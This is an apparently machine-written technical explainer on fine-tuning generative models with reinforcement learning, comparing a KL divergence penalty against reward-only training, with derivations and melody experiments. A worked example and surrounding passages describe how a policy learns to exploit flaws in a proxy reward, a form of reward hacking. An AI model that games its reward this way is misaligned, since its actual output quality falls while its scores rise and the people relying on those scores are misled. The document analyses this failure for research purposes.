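# Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty versus fine-tuning on hand-designed rewards alone

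## Two ways to fine-tune a model that has learned from data

Many generative models are trained in two stages. First, a neural network learns to imitate data, such as sentences, melodies or the character strings that chemists use to write down molecules. Developers then fine-tune the network so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces trial outputs and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. Developers can maximise the reward alone, using the data-trained network only as a starting point, or they can maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from what the network learned from data. Those who train chatbots on human judgments usually include the penalty, while many who train models to solve mathematical and programming problems now leave it out.

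### From imitation to reward

A sequence model produces its output one token at a time. A token may be a word or part of a word, a note, or a character in a molecular formula. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities along a sequence is the probability of the whole sequence. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network so that the sequences in the data become as probable as possible. For a sequence w₁, …, w_T this means minimising

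L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

A word the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a word it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training with this loss greatly narrows the model's choice of next word. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) compares a trained language model, which on average chooses among about 50 candidate words, with an untrained one, which chooses among the whole vocabulary of roughly 10,000.

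Training a network to predict the next token also leaves characteristic faults in its output. During training the network always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own, so early errors lead to later ones. The loss also scores one token at a time, while readers and listeners judge the whole. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes the result: text with correct spelling and passable grammar that drifts from topic to topic, and melodies that wander without a theme or get stuck on one note.

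Reinforcement learning offers a way to train on the whole output. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a sequence model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The policy is therefore the model being fine-tuned, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x. Since the reward usually arrives only when the output is complete, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats the entire response as a single action. This agrees with the token-by-token description because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

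REINFORCE, the oldest training rule of this kind, samples an output from the policy, computes its reward and compares that with an average reward. It raises the probability of the output's tokens if the reward is above average and lowers it if the reward is below. The rule uses only the reward's value, not its derivative, so the reward can be any score that a computer can calculate.

Most current systems use one of two refinements. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network to estimate how much better each token choice was than expected, and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network. PPO's limit applies only to the change from one version of the policy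 to the next, so over many updates the policy can still move far from the data-trained model.

### Where the reward comes from

A hand-designed reward is a score computed by rules that people wrote. Such rewards differ in how much of the goal they cover, and a heuristic reward covers only part of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used a three-part heuristic reward to improve a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to almost anything. It did so because such replies are common in its training data and fit nearly every context. The first part of the reward lowers a reply's score in proportion to how likely a data-trained model is to answer it with one of eight dull sentences from a hand-made list. The second lowers a turn's score if it resembles the same speaker's previous turn. The third, which has half of the total weight, raises the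 score of replies that cohere with the conversation so far.

A checkable reward tests an output directly, for instance by comparing a model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or by running unit tests on a program. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Its last stage used reinforcement learning with such tests on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was later trained with the same kind of reward on a much larger scale.

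A reward model, by contrast, is a network that learns from people how to score responses. For InstructGPT, whose approach ChatGPT later followed, OpenAI collected human comparisons between responses to about 33,000 prompts and trained a network to predict which response people would prefer. OpenAI then trained the policy to produce responses that this network scored highly.

Rules have clear advantages over a learned reward model. Scoring an output with a rule takes almost no resources, while a reward model needs tens of thousands of human judgments. Anyone can read a rule and change it if it turns out wrong. Rules can also correct what a model learns from data. Jaques and colleagues point out that training data may contain biases, and that networks often fail to learn high-level structure even when the examples have it. After training on 30,000 songs, their network had still not learned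 to avoid repeating a note, which a one-line rule can specify.

Rules of this kind are rarely complete. Jaques and colleagues call their rules of melody an incomplete measure of success. Li and colleagues concede that their list of eight sentences cannot cover every dull reply, and hope that the others lie close to the listed ones in the network's internal representation. They added the coherence term because a reply could otherwise score highly while being ungrammatical or irrelevant.

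Ranzato and colleagues trained models to write news headlines and scored them by two standard measures of overlap with a human-written headline: BLEU, which counts how much of the output appears in the human text, and ROUGE-2, which counts how many of the human text's word pairs appear in the output. Training on ROUGE-2 raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU raised both scores, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. Ranzato and colleagues conclude that one should train on the metric that the final test will use. But for a developer who cares about good headlines rather than either metric, the results also show that optimising one reasonable score can lower another. This is the usual situation with a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality its designers actually want.

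Checkable rewards narrow the gap between the behavior that is rewarded and the behavior that is intended, but they don't always close it. A model can reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and code that passes its unit tests can still fail in cases the tests don't cover.

### Measuring the distance from the data

If the rules are incomplete, the data-trained model may still hold much of what they omit, such as grammar, style and the look of a plausible molecule. To preserve it, developers keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model π_ref, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same outcomes it is

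KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from q, the first distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order matters. Take a choice between two outcomes, with q = (0.9, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.5):

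KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

If q puts all its probability on the first outcome, KL(q‖p) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(p‖q) becomes infinite, because an outcome that is possible under p has zero probability under q.

Fine-tuning normally uses the penalty KL(policy‖reference), which discourages adding new outputs much more than dropping old ones. If a policy stops producing outputs that account for half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the penalty is only about 0.69 nats. It is much larger if the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

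### The two objectives

Reward-only training looks for the policy that maximises the expected reward, averaged over prompts x:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ].

The penalised objective subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a penalty weight β:

J_β(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Setting β to zero turns the second formula into the first. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, leaving less room to pursue reward. Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the divergence by it, which rescales the objective but doesn't change the best policy.

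Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward is 1 for the first output and 0 for the second.

| Policy | Expected reward (β = 0) | KL from reference | Penalised, β = 0.1 | Penalised, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), unchanged | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

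The policy that always gives the first output scores highest on reward alone and at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it scores worse than no fine-tuning, and the best of the three is the policy that still gives the unrewarded output one time in ten. That remaining tenth is waste if the reward is exactly what the designers want, but it may include outputs worth keeping if the reward is a rough rule with exceptions. Most of the disagreement over the penalty is about which of these cases a given task resembles.

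### Origins in control theory and text generation

The penalised objective predates its use on generative models and comes from optimal control, the study of how to steer a system through a series of states at the least total cost. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that, when left alone, moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. A controller can rescale those probabilities. The cost at each step is a cost for the current state plus a penalty for the rescaling, which is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities of the next state. In a later paper, Todorov presents the divergence as a measure of how "large" an action is.

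In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) wrote the same cost for whole trajectories. It is KL(p‖q) plus the expected state cost, where p is the controlled behaviour and q is the uncontrolled behaviour. They named this class "KL control problems" and showed that it includes path integral control, an earlier method of Kappen's, as a special case. Their objective becomes the fine-tuning objective when p is the policy, q is the reference model and the state cost is the negative of the reward.

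These early formulas give the divergence a fixed weight of one. A later paper, *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, adds an adjustable multiplier in the same position as β and notes that the objective becomes pure reward as the multiplier goes to zero.

Control theorists used the KL term largely for mathematical reasons. It let Todorov turn the central equation of the problem, which is normally nonlinear and hard to solve, into a linear one. It also gives the best policy a closed form that carries over to fine-tuning. The uncontrolled behaviour was not especially worth preserving: it is a random walk on a graph in one of Todorov's examples, and a random choice among permitted moves in the block-stacking task of Kappen and colleagues. Staying close to the uncontrolled behaviour preserves something learned only when that behaviour is a model trained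 on data.

The first neural text generators to use reinforcement learning had no divergence penalty. Ranzato and colleagues started from a data-trained model because REINFORCE from a random start, with about 10,000 words to choose from at every step, never converged in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, first trains on data alone. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sequence and the likelihood loss to the rest, and gradually extends REINFORCE to earlier words until it covers the whole sequence. On German–English translation, this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. Li and colleagues also began with a data-trained model, using some 80 million pairs of subtitle lines, and then maximised their heuristic reward in simulated conversations between two agents.

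Jaques and colleagues object that such methods assume a complete reward, and that reinforcement learning then overwrites the policy learned from data. As a description of the training objectives this is broadly right, though the data did not disappear altogether. BLEU compares each output with a human text. And the coherence term of Li and colleagues includes the log-probability of the reply under the data-trained model, which is close to one half of a KL penalty, as the divergence splits into two parts:

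−KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log π_ref(y|x) ] − E_{y∼π}[ log π(y|x) ].

The first part rewards outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. The second is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. With the first part alone, the objective is highest for a policy that always gives the single best-scoring reply. The entropy part rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several replies.

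*Sequence Tutor* combined the two lines of work. Jaques and colleagues kept a fixed copy of the data-trained network throughout fine-tuning and used both parts of the divergence, as KL control does. They compared the resulting model on melodies with one that learned from the rules alone.

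## What the penalised objective asks for, and how its weight sets the balance

The penalised objective has exactly one best policy. It gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The penalty weight β sets how steep that growth is. Reward-only training has one best policy if a single output has the highest reward, and infinitely many if several outputs tie.

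### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. As a sum over outputs, the penalised objective is

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Dividing by β, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β), brings everything under one logarithm:

J_β(π) / β = Σ_y π(y) log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerator π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is never negative, but it doesn't sum to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

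π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Now replace the numerator by Z · π_β(y). The logarithm splits in two, log Z comes out of the sum because the probabilities π(y) add up to one, and the rest is minus a KL divergence:

J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π_β ).

Only the second term depends on the policy. It is zero when the policy equals the tilted distribution and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only maximiser, and its score is β log Z. Maximising reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence from the tilted distribution. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another consequence of the identity, that a policy's score falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the policy's divergence from the optimum. The argument needs Z to be finite,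 which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper limit.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, by differentiating the objective under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would improve the objective. A well-rewarded output therefore gains probability until the penalty offsets its advantage in reward.

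When two outputs are compared, Z cancels:

π_β(y) / π_β(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a difference in reward between two outputs multiplies the ratio of their probabilities, while outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. At β = 0.1, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

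In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) checked a trained language model against this formula, which was already familiar in control theory. Their reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive a text is. They estimated the tilted distribution's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their policies still received noticeably less reward than the tilted distribution at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate needed too many samples to be practical. A training run may therefore stop well short of the target the formula gives.

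### What happens as the weight falls

It is easier to work with t = 1/β, since t = 0 gives the reference model and larger t means a weaker penalty. Let R be the expected reward under the tilted distribution. Differentiating the formula for π_β gives

dπ_β(y)/dt = π_β(y) · ( r(y) − R ),

so an output gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses it otherwise. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over outputs gives the change in expected reward:

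dR/dt = Σ_y π_β(y) r(y) ( r(y) − R ) = Var(r).

The divergence from the reference model is t·R − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is R itself. Hence

dKL/dt = R + t·Var(r) − R = t·Var(r).

Because a variance is never negative, lowering β never reduces the best policy's expected reward or its divergence from the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this result for bounded rewards and adds that, among all policies with a given expected reward, the tilted distribution is the closest to the reference model. Choosing β therefore means choosing a point on the curve of best available trade-offs between reward and divergence.

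The two derivatives also give the rough shape of that curve. While the variance stays about constant, the gain in reward is t·Var(r) and the divergence is t²·Var(r)/2, so the gain is √(2·Var(r)·KL). The first fraction of a nat therefore adds far more reward than the tenth nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, mention that experiments with learned reward models found roughly this square-root relation, and say that their theory does not yet explain it. The approximation explains it at least partly, although it describes the optimum at each β and the experiments measured policies during training.

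None of this concerns true quality. If q(y) is the true quality of an output, the same differentiation gives

dE[q]/dt = Cov(q, r),

the covariance of true quality and proxy reward under the current tilted distribution. Weakening the penalty helps as long as, among the outputs the policy now produces, those with higher scores also tend to be better. Once the policy produces enough high-scoring bad outputs, the covariance turns negative and true quality falls. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout.

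### An example with an exploit

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A is ordinary, B is good and C is worthless, and the proxy reward scores them correctly at 1, 2 and 0. D is an exploit, a worthless output that scores 5 because of a flaw in the reward. The reference model produces D once in a thousand tries.

| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (proxy 1, true 1) | 60% | 51.6% | 39.8% | 10.3% | 0.007% |
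| B (proxy 2, true 2) | 30% | 42.6% | 54.1% | 38.1% | 0.18% |
| C (proxy 0, true 0) | 9.9% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| D (proxy 5, true 0) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 51.3% | 99.8% |
| Expected proxy reward | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 3.43 | 4.99 |
| Expected true quality | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.48 | 0.87 | 0.004 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.10 | 6.88 |

At β = 2 and β = 1, the optimised policy is better than the reference model, mainly because probability has moved from A and C to B. True quality peaks at about 1.49 near β = 0.9 and falls at lower β because of over-optimisation. Reward-only training would put all the probability on D, giving a true quality of zero and a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats.

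Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the exploit's share from one output in 28 to more than half. D becomes more common than B when exp(3/β) exceeds 300, the factor by which B is more common in the reference model. This happens when β falls below 3/ln 300, about 0.53. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of that factor, D's rarity gives only modest protection. If D were a million times rarer still, the threshold would be about 0.15.

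A value of β means little by itself, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. Multiplying all the rewards and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. If a developer rescales the rewards but keeps β fixed, the relative strength of the penalty changes.

### Rewards that only pass or fail

For a checkable reward that is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the whole calculation reduces to one number, the reference model's success rate s. Every correct output gains the same factor exp(1/β), and the success rate of the tilted distribution is

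s·exp(1/β) / ( 1 − s + s·exp(1/β) ).

With s = 10% this gives:

| β | Success rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.298 |

The divergence cannot exceed ln(1/s), which here is ln 10, or about 2.303 nats. Removing every incorrect output and rescaling the rest multiplies each correct output's probability by 1/s, so every remaining output has a log-ratio of ln(1/s), and the divergence, which is their average, has the same value. Near-perfect success therefore requires only a small divergence when the reference model already succeeds occasionally. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the ceiling is about 13.8 nats.

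Dymetman considers β a poor way to specify what one wants. Reaching 90% success takes β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β ≈ 0.455 if it succeeds half the time, while a model already at 90% needs no tilt. He would rather state the intended success rate, estimate the reference model's success rate s from samples, and calculate β from the two. The same problem arises within a single training run, because some prompts are harder than others. At β = 0.1, the target success rate is 99.96% for a prompt that the reference model solves one time in ten, but only 18% for one that it solves once in 100,000 tries.

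### A vanishing penalty and no penalty

As β approaches zero, the incorrect outputs lose all their probability. The correct ones keep their proportions, since they all have the same reward. The limit is the reference model conditioned on success, which is what one would get by sampling from the reference model and throwing away every failure. Dymetman calls it the filtered model. For any policy q that always succeeds,

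KL( q ‖ π_ref ) = KL( q ‖ filtered model ) + ln(1/s),

so of all the policies that never fail, the filtered model is the closest to the reference.

When β is exactly 0, the objective gives the same score to every policy that always answers correctly. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 8% and another with probability 2%. The filtered model gives them 80% and 20% of the time. With β = 0.01, the filtered model scores 0.9770, a policy that always gives the first answer scores 0.9747, and a policy that always gives the second scores 0.9609. Reducing β brings these scores closer together but doesn't change their order as long as β stays above 0. At β = 0, all three policies and every other mixture of the two answers score 1, so which one training reaches depends on the training algorithm and on chance.

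Dymetman's main conclusion is that a tiny β is unlikely in practice to give perfect success while preserving the reference model's variety, though in theory it seems that it should. The filtered model scores highest on the objective, but only by a very small margin and only if the network can represent it. A network that generates one token at a time may be unable to spread its probability over all the correct outputs in the right proportions, but it can easily memorise a single correct output. When β is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs any difference in divergence, so the optimiser favours policies that repeat a few correct outputs.

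His demonstration uses the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, so nine are correct. He restricts the policy so that the third token can depend only on the second, which prevents it from matching the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the best policy he found puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of those three. The filtered model would give about 49% to the other six correct sequences, which this policy almost never produces.

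As Dymetman stresses, the restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. But the closest one by the reversed divergence, KL(filtered model‖policy), is correct only 39% of the time, so a developer who cares mostly about correct answers might well prefer the collapsed policy. More worryingly, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small β without the restriction, even though the filtered model was then within reach. Starting from the solution for a moderate β made the collapse much milder. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction and does not claim a general proof.

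*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a weak penalty can let the probability of the best responses shrink exponentially early in training, even when the reference model gave them a reasonable probability. The proof assumes an idealised policy with a separate parameter for each output and exact gradients. To come within a small distance ε of the highest reward, the penalty weight β has to be of the order of ε. A penalty that weak lets the policy drift freely at first and pulls it back strongly only after those probabilities have shrunk.

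Researchers also disagree about whether the filtered model is worth aiming for. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train explicitly towards it, using divergences other than the usual one. The filtered model is attractive because it keeps the reference model's proportions among correct outputs, but GX-Chen and colleagues see this as a defect. If the reference model strongly favours one correct solution over another, the filtered model does too, and no choice of β will make the rarer one relatively more likely. They therefore raise the reward for rare correct outputs. The reference model's proportions are worth preserving if they reflect something useful, such as natural phrasing, and much less so if they are accidents of the training data.

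### What the two parts of the penalty do

The usual penalty gives the same weight to its two parts, the likelihood of the outputs under the reference model and the entropy of the policy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate them. With a weight ℓ on the likelihood term and h on the entropy, the objective is

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + ℓ · E_{y∼π}[ log π_ref(y) ] + h · H(π),

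where H(π) is the entropy, and the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(ℓ/h) · exp( r(y)/h ).

Setting both weights to β gives back the tilted distribution. Setting one of them to zero shows what the other does by itself.

In the four-output example with a weight of 1, the full penalty holds the exploit's share to 3.6%. With the entropy term alone, the reference probabilities drop out of the formula, the exploit's share is 93%, and true quality is 0.11. The entropy term does not depend on which outputs resemble the data. Dymetman's companion paper, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), describes entropy regularisation as the special case of a uniform reference. For text, a uniform reference makes a random string of tokens as likely as a sentence.

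With the likelihood term alone, the best policy always gives the output with the highest value of r(y) + ℓ log π_ref(y). At ℓ = 1 that is B, so the likelihood term removes the exploit and true quality is 2, higher than any in the table. But A disappears too, because variety comes from the entropy term. If ℓ falls below 0.53, the policy switches entirely to D.

Ziegler and colleagues had listed similar purposes for their penalty. It served as an entropy bonus and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task's definition, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

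A single weight β can't separately control how varied the policy's responses are and how strongly the reference model influences them. Suppose a reward is learned from human comparisons in which 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer another. Slocum and colleagues show that if the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy favours the majority's choice by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.1, within the range that developers commonly use, that choice appears 99.9999% of the time. Setting h, the weight on entropy, to 1 would restore the 80–20 split. Slocum and colleagues propose making h larger than ℓ, the weight on the reference model's log-probabilities, but warn that quality declines when h is too large.

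*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best penalised policy gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. This is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. The probability of an output could be one in a million, and a policy that produces the other options that rarely has in practice collapsed.

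### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a prior belief on evidence. The reference model is the prior, and the factor exp(r/β) measures how well each output fits the evidence.

In their derivation β is 1 and the reward is never positive, so that exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be a probability. Let it be the probability that an output is acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives

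p(y | acceptable) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / p(acceptable),

which is the tilted distribution, with Z as the overall probability that an output of the reference model is acceptable. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, the best policy writes as the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Other values of β change how much the evidence counts. At β = 0.5 the factor is exp(r) squared, as if two independent judges had both accepted the output, and at β = 0.1 it is as if ten had.

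The penalised objective enters as a way of approximating this posterior. For any policy π, Jensen's inequality gives

log p(acceptable) ≥ E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The right-hand side is the penalised objective with β = 1. Raising this objective brings the policy closer to the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. Sampling from the reference model and discarding bad outputs is another way to approximate the target. They admit that their view so far offers little help in choosing β.

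The Bayesian reading of the penalised objective is exact for text, because adding a token to a sequence has only one possible result. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reading is no longer exact when actions have random consequences. The exact posterior would then change the environment's probabilities as well as the policy, as though the agent could choose to be lucky, which leads to risk-seeking behaviour. The penalised objective leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged and so only approximates the posterior. This matters for a model that acts on a website or talks with a person, because the response to its actions isn't fixed in advance.

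### Does reward-only training aim at a degenerate model?

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to criticise reward-only training. If one output has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward gives that output every time. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it is distinct from reward hacking and poor exploration, because the optimal policy would still collapse even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible output. As evidence, they cite a loss of fluency and variety in earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the expected-reward objective and treats the divergence penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

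The argument is sound as a statement about the optimum, but how much it matters depends on the task. Someone who asks for the solution to an equation has little use for varied answers, and Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output when the prompt asks for something specific. They reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that combining several samples often works better than taking the most likely one.

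The argument is weaker when many outputs share the highest reward, as they do under a pass/fail test. Reward-only training can then collapse onto one correct answer, but it doesn't have to, because there are infinitely many other optima, including the filtered model.

Knowing the optimum also does little to predict where training will stop. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning without a penalty tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it learns only from outputs that the current policy already produces with some frequency. It reweights these outputs, and nothing pushes it towards distant ones. The paper proves for a simplified setting that such training converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the original. For pass/fail rewards, this policy is the filtered model, which a vanishing penalty also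 selects. The examples of collapse in Dymetman and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* show that this outcome isn't guaranteed in general.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that the divergence must be responsible for the success, because maximising reward without one leads to degeneration, while minimising a divergence works well even without maximising a reward. The later success of reasoning models trained without the penalty (β = 0) counts against the claim that reward maximisation alone leads to degeneration. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert accordingly limits the equivalence with divergence minimisation to training that includes the penalty, and says that it doesn't cover all the results obtained with checkable rewards.

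## Experiments with and without the penalty: melodies, molecules and text

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers compared fine-tuning with and without the penalty on small generative models, using rewards that covered only part of what they wanted. Models fine-tuned on the reward alone produced chains of carbon atoms, a question in every turn of a conversation, or the same meaningless string for every prompt. The penalised models kept far more of what they had learned from data, though some also exploited the reward. Experiments on molecules and images since 2025 have mostly had similar results, but they also show that the form of the penalty matters.

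### A reward made of melody rules

For their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues extracted single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a file format that stores notes rather than sound. They trained a small recurrent network, with one layer of 100 cells, to predict which of 38 possible notes and rests came next. It was right 92% of the time on songs outside the training set. But the melodies it generated were dull, with many rests and little variation, and 63.3% of the notes belonged to an excessively long repetition.

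The reward came from a textbook on melodic composition. It favours melodies that stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolve large leaps, use harmonious intervals, have a single highest and a single lowest note, and introduce and repeat short motifs. It penalises excessive repetition of a note and melodies that closely match themselves one, two or three beats later. The weights are very unequal. Each excessive repetition subtracts 100 points, while a unique highest or lowest note adds only 3, awarded at the end of the melody.

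Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant c, which is the penalty weight β. They tried several values and chose 0.5 because its melodies sounded best to them. At that weight, a penalty of 100 multiplies a melody's probability in the tilted distribution by e⁻²⁰⁰, which in effect forbids it. A reward of 3 multiplies the probability by e⁶, about 400, which is a strong incentive. However, the training also halves the value of a reward for each note of delay, so a reward of 3 at the end of a melody is worth only about 0.003 ten notes earlier.

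### Three ways to learn from the reference model

The experiment used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each possible next note. Training moves each estimate towards a target that combines the immediate reward with the estimated value of what follows. Jaques and colleagues compared three targets. In the formulas below, s is the melody so far, a is the next note, s′ is the melody with a added, and γ = 0.5 is the discount on future reward.

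The first method simply adds the reference model's log-probability to the reward:

target for Q(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + log π_ref(a|s) + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

This is the divergence penalty without its entropy term, so the best policy writes the same melody every time. Jaques and colleagues therefore sampled notes after training with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). Sampling makes the melodies vary, but the training target is still computed as if the best note were chosen at every later step.

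Ψ-learning replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum:

target for Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + log π_ref(a|s) + γ · log Σ_{a′} exp Ψ(s′, a′).

Suppose two continuations each have the value 2 and the others add almost nothing to the sum. The maximum is 2, but the log-sum is 2 + ln 2, or about 2.69. The extra 0.69 is the entropy of an even choice between the two. Ψ-learning therefore includes both halves of the penalty, and its best policy chooses notes in proportion to exp(Ψ).

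G-learning splits Ψ into log π_ref + G and trains the network to estimate only G:

target for G(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + γ · log Σ_{a′} π_ref(a′|s′) exp G(s′, a′).

The policy then multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(G). Substituting log π_ref + G for Ψ turns the second target into the third, so the two methods have the same optimum. Any difference between the resulting models comes from how well a network learns Ψ or G.

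### What happened to the melodies

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and checked them against the rules.

| | Data only | Q with log-probability bonus | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodic leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
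| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

All three methods almost eliminated excessive repetition, the fault with the largest penalty. Unique highest notes became rarer, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small reward for them. The discount may also have contributed. G-learning did much worse than Ψ-learning on most rules even though the two have the same optimum, so these results depend on the training method as well as the objective.

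A fourth model started from the same data-trained network and learned from the rules alone. The average log-probability of its notes under the reference model fell to −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or 1/38, which is what each note would have if the reference model gave every note the same probability. The rules alone therefore preserved little of the original note choices. Jaques and colleagues call the policy essentially random with respect to the reference model, though the notes need not have been random. The reference model strongly favours some notes over others, so notes picked uniformly at random would have had an even lower average log-probability. The three penalised models stayed above −3.65 throughout three million training steps.

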